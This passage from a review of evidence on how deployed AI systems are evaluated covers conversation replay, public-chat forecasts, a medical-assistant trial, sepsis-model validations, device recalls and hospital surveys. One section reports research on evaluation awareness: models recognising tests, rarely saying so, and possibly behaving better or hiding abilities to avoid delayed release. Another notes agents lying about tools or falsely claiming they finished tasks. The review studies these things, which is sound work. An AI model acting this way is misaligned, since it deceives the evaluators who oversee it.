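Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to businesses, and API traffic, which comes from companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also excluded the coding agent Codex, OpenAI employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The remaining conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

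This excludes much of what a hospital, bank or public agency would do with the model. A caseworker may attach a tenancy agreement, and an insurer's software may send thousands of near-identical requests through the API. Failure rates in ordinary chats may differ from those in organisational use, and the study provides no way to convert one into the other. The method could still work for organisations. If a provider offered the benefits agency a new version of its fraud model, the agency could run last month's claims through it, use the results to predict how many claims it would flag over the next month, and then compare the prediction with the actual number.

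Agents are harder to replay because their actions can have effects outside the conversation. An unreleased agent with access to live systems might delete a file or leak data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the agent's tools in a test based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

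Another model then compared a real session with an imitation and guessed which was real. Without the extra information, it mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the imitations are realistic. The study also includes forecasts for an agent based on GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with what that agent did later, so it does not yet provide evidence of predictive validity.

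### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors cannot normally replay a provider's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates in the new replies with those in ChatGPT.

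For the three most recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. In a direct comparison, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way. These predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a buyer could not rely on them to choose between two similar models.

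Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, than for the other kinds. The exact figure is doubtful because they also give an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes all six. A larger error is still plausible, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, while an agent may take hundreds of steps.

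Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal that it knew a statement was false. When the model that marked the replies couldn't see this reasoning, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty became much less accurate.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and their order was almost the same in both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may reflect the models' general quality. Neither ranking has been checked against real use at the other companies. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies.

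### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide an ability that could delay its release. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on such disclosures would therefore miss most cases. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Replays contain fewer signs of a test because real users wrote the messages.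 Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaved differently in it. A fraud classifier that reads fixed fields on a form has no comparable ability to recognise tests.

### Tests that leave out the user

Deployment simulation ends with the model's reply, but in many organisations the result also depends on what a person tells the model and does with its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

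Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

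Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

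| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care. They did worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

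Part of the loss occurred before participants received any advice. The models' replies to participants included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when the models were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those 16, the participant described more symptoms later.

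Further errors arose when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. In one extreme case, two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

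Two common ways of testing medical models would not have predicted these results. For one of them, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario.

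Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would perform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model and a scenario, they chose the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none, while real people's choices varied much more. Where simulated patients scored ten percentage points higher on level of care, real people scored only about two or three points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

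The scoring may exaggerate the 60-point gap between models alone and people using them in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For level of care, which had a single right answer, the gap was about 12 points or more. The participants were also not ill, so they lacked a real patient's worry and first-hand knowledge.

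The data come from August to October 2024. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the percentages should not be applied to them. The comparison between kinds of test is more likely to still apply. An exam requires no conversation, and a simulated patient describes symptoms more consistently than a real person does, so neither measures how well a model handles a vague or forgetful user. Stronger models could score higher on both tests without getting better at this.

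### Diagnosis on simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested a much stronger system but also did not include real patients. Microsoft AI published its own announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside the paper. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of experts. It selects which questions to ask about the patient's history, which tests to order and when to change its working diagnosis (KSL, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

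This is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to work out which information it needs. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters (via KSL) that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary".

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
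| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO clearly beat the physicians on both sets, but the size of its lead depended on the conditions Microsoft set for them. On the complex cases, it was almost four times as accurate as physicians without references, but only 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that an earlier version scored up to 85%, more than four times the physicians' rate.

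EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that the simulations did not show how patients would fare. A lower-cost version was 81% accurate on the complex cases, but its savings were estimated from the benchmark rather than measured in a hospital.

The Bean trial also suggests a gap between simulated cases and real patients. A simulated case can supply the recorded answer whenever the system asks the right question, but a real patient may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain started or leave out a medicine. MAI-DxO might handle this well because it asks follow-up questions, but its 83% score does not show whether it does, or whether a doctor who disagreed with the system would change their mind.

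Testing on real records closes only part of this gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model cases that included patients an emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. It correctly suspected lupus, an autoimmune disease, in a patient with inflammation of the heart. But by the time a record exists, hospital staff have already questioned the patient and decided what to write down.

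Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This would test the system on what real patients say. Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Silent trials in hospitals

The planned study resembles a silent trial, which keeps a system's outputs from the staff who make the decisions. In a hospital, engineers typically connect the finished model to the live patient records, and the model scores each new patient when staff would need the result. The hospital stores the score, and staff treat the patient as usual. Once the outcome is clear, researchers compare it with the stored score, preferably using error limits that they set before the trial.

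A silent trial exposes the model to today's patients, including the missing values and late laboratory results that a cleaned-up dataset may hide. The kidney model for infants had an AUC of 0.90 in earlier testing, but this fell to 0.50 in its silent trial. If a hospital had relied on the earlier result, the model would have given clinicians scores no better than chance. The developers were able to correct the causes because no treatment depended on the model yet.

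A silent trial can also measure accuracy better than a study of a system in use, because staff can't act on the predictions and change the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would get worse without extra care. A silent trial would show that 30% of the flags are correct. If staff see the flags and prevent 10 of those 30 cases, only 20% of the flags appear correct.

The results are only as reliable as the outcomes researchers compare them with, which were a common weakness in the trials the scoping review covered. Without formal guidelines, two hospitals may both report a successful silent trial after very different amounts of checking. To learn how much fraud the model had missed, investigators at the benefits agency would have to look into some claims it did not flag.

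Collecting enough cases also takes time. If a ward has two patients a week with the condition in question, it needs almost a year to collect 100 cases. The result applies to that ward and period, so accuracy at other hospitals has to be tested separately.

Even a long and careful silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to a model's flags, because staff do not see them. Suppose a model flags 75% of the patients who are about to get worse, but staff act on only 60% of those flags. The flags then lead to action for 45% of these patients. Staff may also act on false alarms or stop checking patients whom the model has not flagged.

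Skilled staff do not necessarily use good advice well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and did worse than the system alone. In another study they cite, physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. A silent trial could have measured either system's accuracy correctly and still given a false impression of how much it would help staff. To measure that help, a hospital has to show the outputs to some staff and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who do not see them.

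## Studies of systems already in use

Once hospital staff can act on a system's outputs, researchers can compare its scores with the outcomes of every patient it covers. They have done this repeatedly with models that predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so a warning is most useful when it arrives before doctors suspect sepsis.

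### A sepsis model and its replacement

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021. That year, a team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

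At the threshold the team studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those in which sepsis developed. Of every 100 patients it flagged, about 12 had sepsis and 88 did not. Fewer than three of the 100 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. For every 100 patients it flagged, the model missed about 25 others with sepsis.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could mean only that a doctor already suspected an infection. When researchers in a later study counted only the predictions the original model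 made before treatment began, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It no longer relies on the same definition, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

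| | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged stays with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and its results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Still, 74 to 87 of every 100 patients it flagged did not have sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the figure was 87, almost the same as in 2021, although the revised model detected a much larger share of sepsis cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is only rough.

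The averages also hide differences between sites that a hospital would have to measure for itself. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model's first-hour scores are also unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there, not 60%.

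Hospitals can also get very different results from the same model depending on whether they evaluate one score per stay or the scores throughout it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the revised model was running silently and without local tuning. They first gave each stay a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

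The single-score method favours the model because it does not count false alarms that come long before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, useful alerts. The 14.5% figure applies to a hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list, and the 4% figure to one that expects a nurse to respond to every alert.

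In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version of a sepsis prediction model silently on 198,494 visits in another Massachusetts health system and scored it against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was highest, at 0.94, for the definition that US regulators use to judge hospitals, and was 0.89 for the definition on which the model was trained. But so few patients met the regulators' definition that only 6.8% of flagged patients had sepsis by that standard, compared with 11.4% under the training definition. A buyer who compared only AUCs would wrongly expect fewer false alarms under the regulators' definition.

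*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers five of Epic's older tools, including the original sepsis model, and reports that outside researchers generally found lower and more variable AUCs than the company had. Despite poor results, more than 100 organisations still used the original sepsis model in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version.

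### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can predict its target accurately and still harm people if the target is the wrong one. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm that ranked patients by their predicted health care costs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

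An invented example shows why a held-out test could not reveal this problem. Suppose each chronic illness adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,000 to a Black patient's, and the programme admits anyone with predicted costs of at least $12,000. A White patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs six. If the model predicts everyone's costs perfectly, a held-out test will show no errors, even when the results are broken down by race. Testing more patients or monitoring the model in use would not reveal the problem either, because each year's costs would match the predictions.

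The problem can be seen only by comparing the scores with a different measure, such as the number of illnesses or blood test results. Anyone with the medical records could have made this comparison before deployment. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias by one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

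Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, call this problem label bias. Users of their checklist judge whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' health or needs. They applied it to four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and had concerns about the target in each. A return to hospital measures use of care, which depends partly on insurance and on willingness to seek help. None of the validation studies they found had compared the models' performance for Black and White patients.

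### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender. The model predicts that 3,000 of them have a 40% chance of defaulting, and the lender refuses them. Of the 7,000 who get loans, 5% default, just as the model predicted. Now suppose that only 10% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The lender has turned away 2,700 people who would have repaid, instead of the 1,800 it expected, but its records look the same in both cases because they don't show what refused applicants would have done. A held-out test made up of past loans has the same gap, because it includes only people the lender accepted. Retraining on the new loans would not correct the mistake either.

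The lender could test the model's prediction by approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. If it lent to 300 of them and 30 defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate would run from about 7% to 14%, which excludes the model's prediction of 40%. But if the model were right, about 120 of the 300 would default, so the experiment could be expensive. It would be cheaper to use the credit records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, though they may differ from other refused applicants and may have received different terms.

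The benefits agency has the opposite problem. Its officers investigate flagged claims, so they learn which flags were wrong, but nobody checks unflagged claims. If missed fraud is as rare as in the original test, even a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would probably include only about five fraudulent ones, which would give a very rough estimate of how common missed fraud is.

Hospitals observe what happens to most of their patients, but their records can have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but neither the doctor nor the model suspected it, the records would show no case and the study would count the model as correct.

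### Alerts that change the result

When staff act on an alert and prevent the predicted harm, the alert looks like a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The model's observed AUC fell sharply as staff treated more of the flagged patients and as the treatment became more effective, although the model had not changed. A hospital might therefore mistake the decline for a fault in the model and switch it off when it was helping to save lives.

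Ansari and colleagues propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the earlier example of 100 flagged patients, 30% of the flags were correct, but only 20% appeared correct because staff had prevented 10 cases. If the hospital has 1,000 patients, the model flagged a tenth of them and lowered the outcome rate among all patients by one percentage point, an effect of −0.01. The formula gives 0.20 − (−0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 0.30, which matches the true 30%.

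The hard part is estimating the effect of deployment. Ansari and colleagues multiply the effect of treatment on a treated patient by the share of patients treated, both before and after deployment, and subtract the earlier result from the later one. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and the share treated rises from 10% to 15%, the effect of deployment is (−0.20 × 0.15) − (−0.20 × 0.10), or −0.01.

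The correction worked well in simulations, but there it had the information it needs. In a hospital, analysts would have to account for everything that affects both which patients get treated and how those patients fare, and no test can confirm that the analysts have done so. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet apply to a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

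Alerts can also distort the results in the other direction. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. In the four-site comparison, only the revised model triggered alerts while the original ran in the background, so any such effect would have favoured the revised one. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. The good results from silent running in Massachusetts also suggest that most of the improvement is real.

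### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls provide evidence on many products at once. Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route does not require a prospective test on people.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. The count of events exaggerates the number of separate problems, because one device could contribute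 several. About 3.4% of devices had a recall within a year of clearance and 8.2% within five years, so recalls were still concentrated early on when counted by device.

Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate adjusts for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

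In a newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between recalls and the lack of a clinical performance study. They followed 903 devices until August 2024, of which 43 were recalled. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Both analyses use the FDA's list of AI devices over nearly the same period, so the newer one is not an independent check.

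Hardware probably explains part of the raw difference, and the 2025 analysis did not adjust for it. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can have a faulty cable or a loose part, which a study of its software's accuracy would not reveal.

Other explanations are plausible. A company that pays for clinical studies may also do more careful work in general, including writing better software, and that could be the reason for fewer recalls. When a device has many users, they have more chances to notice a fault, and a large public company may have more staff to investigate complaints. Recalls therefore partly measure how hard people look for problems. A device that few hospitals use could be worse than a recalled one and never appear in the records. Some manufacturers may also have run studies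 that the FDA's public summaries do not mention.

Recalled devices that had undergone prospective trials averaged 2.0 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested only on past data. If clinical studies prevented recalls by exposing faults, prospective trials might be expected to prevent the most, because they are the most realistic. The numbers are too small to settle the question. On this evidence, a missing clinical study is a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, but nobody can say how many recalls a requirement for such studies would prevent.

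### When operational records can support a comparison

Organisations usually keep recall counts, complaint logs and incident reports for purposes other than comparing systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines when such records can support a claim that one system is better than another. Its main example is automated driving. California required companies to report how often a test car's automated system disengaged, but the companies drove on different roads in different conditions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Federal crash reports do not include the number of miles driven, so a company with more cars may report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

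Lin and colleagues set out five conditions for a valid comparison. Suppose two benefits agencies want to compare their fraud models by counting complaints about held payments:

| Condition | What the agencies would have to establish |
|---|---|
| The outcome measures the quality in question | Complaints track wrongly held payments, not just claimants' readiness to complain |
| The opportunity for failure is known | How many claims each model scored |
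| The settings match | Both models handled similar claimants and types of claim |
| Both sides record events in the same way | Both agencies count telephone calls as well as letters |
| Outsiders can examine the evidence | Who had the data, who chose the comparison and whether anyone else can repeat it |

An agency that received 100 complaints from 100,000 claims would have fewer complaints than one that received 200 from 500,000, but a higher rate, at 1.0 per 1,000 claims against 0.4. Comparing the rates would still be unfair if only the first agency printed a complaints number on every letter.

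The last condition is hard to meet because the organisation with the best data often has an interest in the result. An analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver could relate crashes to distance because it used the company's own mileage records. Lin and colleagues do not reject such work, but they ask companies to disclose their definitions and methods and, where possible, let others repeat the analysis.

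Their paper is an argument from one industry and contains no new measurements, but its conditions help to sort the evidence from medicine. The comparison of the two sepsis models meets most of them, because both versions scored the same patients under one definition of sepsis. Recall counts do not meet the condition on opportunity for failure, since nobody knows how often doctors used each device. Incident reports have the same weakness. *From model failure to system harm* describes 266 reports about machine learning devices, of which 16% involved actual harm, but without the number of uses this percentage cannot show how often the devices hurt anyone.

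Such records are still useful for monitoring. If complaints to one agency double in a month while its caseload and recording rules stay the same, the agency has good reason to investigate at once, even though the number of complaints does not show how many payments it held wrongly.

### Selection, new versions and the missing comparison

Researchers do not choose systems to study at random. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* says that evidence is concentrated on sepsis because it must be treated quickly and hospitals already record how quickly they treat it. Epic's model was also in use at university hospitals whose staff had the data and skills to evaluate it. A lender or employer that buys a scoring model has less reason to publish the model's errors. We therefore cannot infer from the published results how well the average deployed system works,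 or even whether it works better or worse than Epic's.

Systems also change faster than researchers can evaluate them. In 2021, the Michigan team published results based on patients from 2018 and 2019, and Epic released the replacement a year later. The four-site study of that replacement appeared in February 2026. Each of those sites had tuned the model on its own patients, so hospitals with the same product were using different models. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology have had software updates.

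Even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not show whether patients are better off with the system than without it. When the revised sepsis model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. That is enough time to help, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

Studies that do report fewer deaths often lack a fair comparison. In one study of another sepsis system, when staff confirmed a patient's alert within three hours, that patient was 18.7% less likely to die in hospital than other flagged patients, after statistical adjustment. But staff may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or when more nurses are on shift, and both also affect survival. Dutta and colleagues cite a hospital where the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts from Epic's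 original model began. That hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no lives.

A hospital can make a fair comparison by switching on the system in randomly chosen wards first. This is easiest at the start, because once staff rely on the alerts, withholding them may put patients at risk. Few manufacturers or hospitals have measured the effect on patients. The count in the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* works out to about one cleared device in 450.

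## Surveys and compliance records of what organisations test

Few makers of medical AI have measured its effect on patients, but a hospital can check a model on its own records before relying on it. The American Hospital Association asks hospitals about such checks in its yearly survey on information technology. The questions cover predictive AI connected to a hospital's electronic records. Predictive AI here means models that classify patients or give them risk scores, as the sepsis models do.

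### Hospitals

Among the US hospitals that answered, 66% used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The users also reported how many of their models they had checked:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
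| Checked at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored at least some models after deployment | not asked | 79% |

The share that checked at least some models barely changed. The growth came from hospitals that extended their checks to most of their models. The share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without having checked most of their models for bias fell from about 37% in 2023 to about 31% in 2024. For accuracy, the share fell from 24% to 21%, so by this measure testing grew faster than use.

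However, the number of unchecked models can grow even when the number of hospitals that check "all or most" of their models doesn't fall. Between the two surveys, the share of users with models for billing rose from 36% to 61%, and the share with models for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A hospital that checked three of its four models at first and seven of ten later would be in the "all or most" group both times, but would have three unchecked models instead of one.

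Two accuracy figures from this survey series are in circulation, 61% and 82%. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Those numbers come from the 2023 round and almost certainly count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since they nearly match the 63% and 44% in the table. The 82% figure comes from 2024 and also includes hospitals that checked only a few. Like for like, the share evaluating accuracy rose by eight percentage points on the stricter measure and two on the looser one, not the 21 points that comparing 61% with 82% would suggest.

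Small and independent hospitals use predictive AI less and test it less. In 2024, 96% of the largest hospitals used it, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100 beds. Hospitals in a larger system were more than twice as likely to use it as independent ones (86% against 37%), and were also more likely to report checking models locally. Hospitals that built their own models checked them more often than those that bought models, according to McDill. Paige Nong, who led the study McDill describes, warned that poorer hospitals buy models designed for patients who may be very different from their own.

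Bought models may need local checking the most. The revised Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different sites. A small hospital that installs such a model as delivered has more to learn from a local test than a university hospital that has tuned its own, but it is less likely to run one.

All of these figures are self-reported. The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, who is asked to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's technology, and nobody inspects the test results. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The analysts weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and similar features, but weighting cannot correct for differences in how seriously hospitals take testing. If hospitals that use models but did not answer in 2024 were half as likely to have checked most of their models for bias as those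 that did answer, the true share would be about 43%, not 57%. Some of the apparent improvement could also be due to less careful hospitals dropping out between the rounds.

In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked them for bias. Very few reported no checks at all, so at most hospitals without a confirmed check, the best-informed person available did not know whether one had been done.

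The percentages also do not distinguish a good check from a poor one. A hospital could truthfully report that it had evaluated its sepsis model for accuracy even if it had given each stay a single score, the more flattering of the two methods that Tuttle and colleagues compared.

### Which properties testers name

Practitioners also put accuracy first when they describe their own testing. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people which properties of a machine learning model they usually test. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, invited participants from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company.

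The 22 people gave 128 answers, which the researchers sorted into 44 groups. About 19% of the answers concerned accuracy and related measures. Speed and bias each accounted for about 6%. Drift, the gradual change in data that can make a tested model unreliable, came up only twice. Fairness also came up twice, and privacy came up once.

The sample is tiny and was not random, so these percentages are weak evidence about industry as a whole. The question included the words "do you (or should you)", so participants could list tests they didn't run, and the results probably overstate how much they test. Even so, hardly anyone mentioned drift. An organisation staffed by such people would probably run the benefits agency's held-out test on 1,000 claims and do no further testing.

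### Teams that build agents

No association surveys every organisation that deploys agents, so the evidence comes from volunteers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They began with large technology companies in their professional network, then looked for teams in other industries and of other sizes. They also advertised an online survey at Berkeley events, on an online course and on social media. Of the 306 respondents, 86 worked on agents in production or on pilot. Technology and finance were the most common fields.

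Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. These methods can reveal failures, but often only after a user has encountered them. The other five teams built their own benchmark sets. One wrote its cases from scratch with expert answers, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

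Most of these teams had practical reasons for going without. Regulated fields have little public data, and experts can take months to write and label test cases. One company's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. Its builders could not check most outputs automatically, and learned of some mistakes only later, through lost money or delays to patients. Each customer may also have its own tools and rules, so a test set made for one does not fit the next.

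Most teams have people check the agent's work instead of running formal tests. The survey's headline figure, that 74% of deployed agents depend on human checking, comes from only 31 responses, 23 of which reported such checking. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%.

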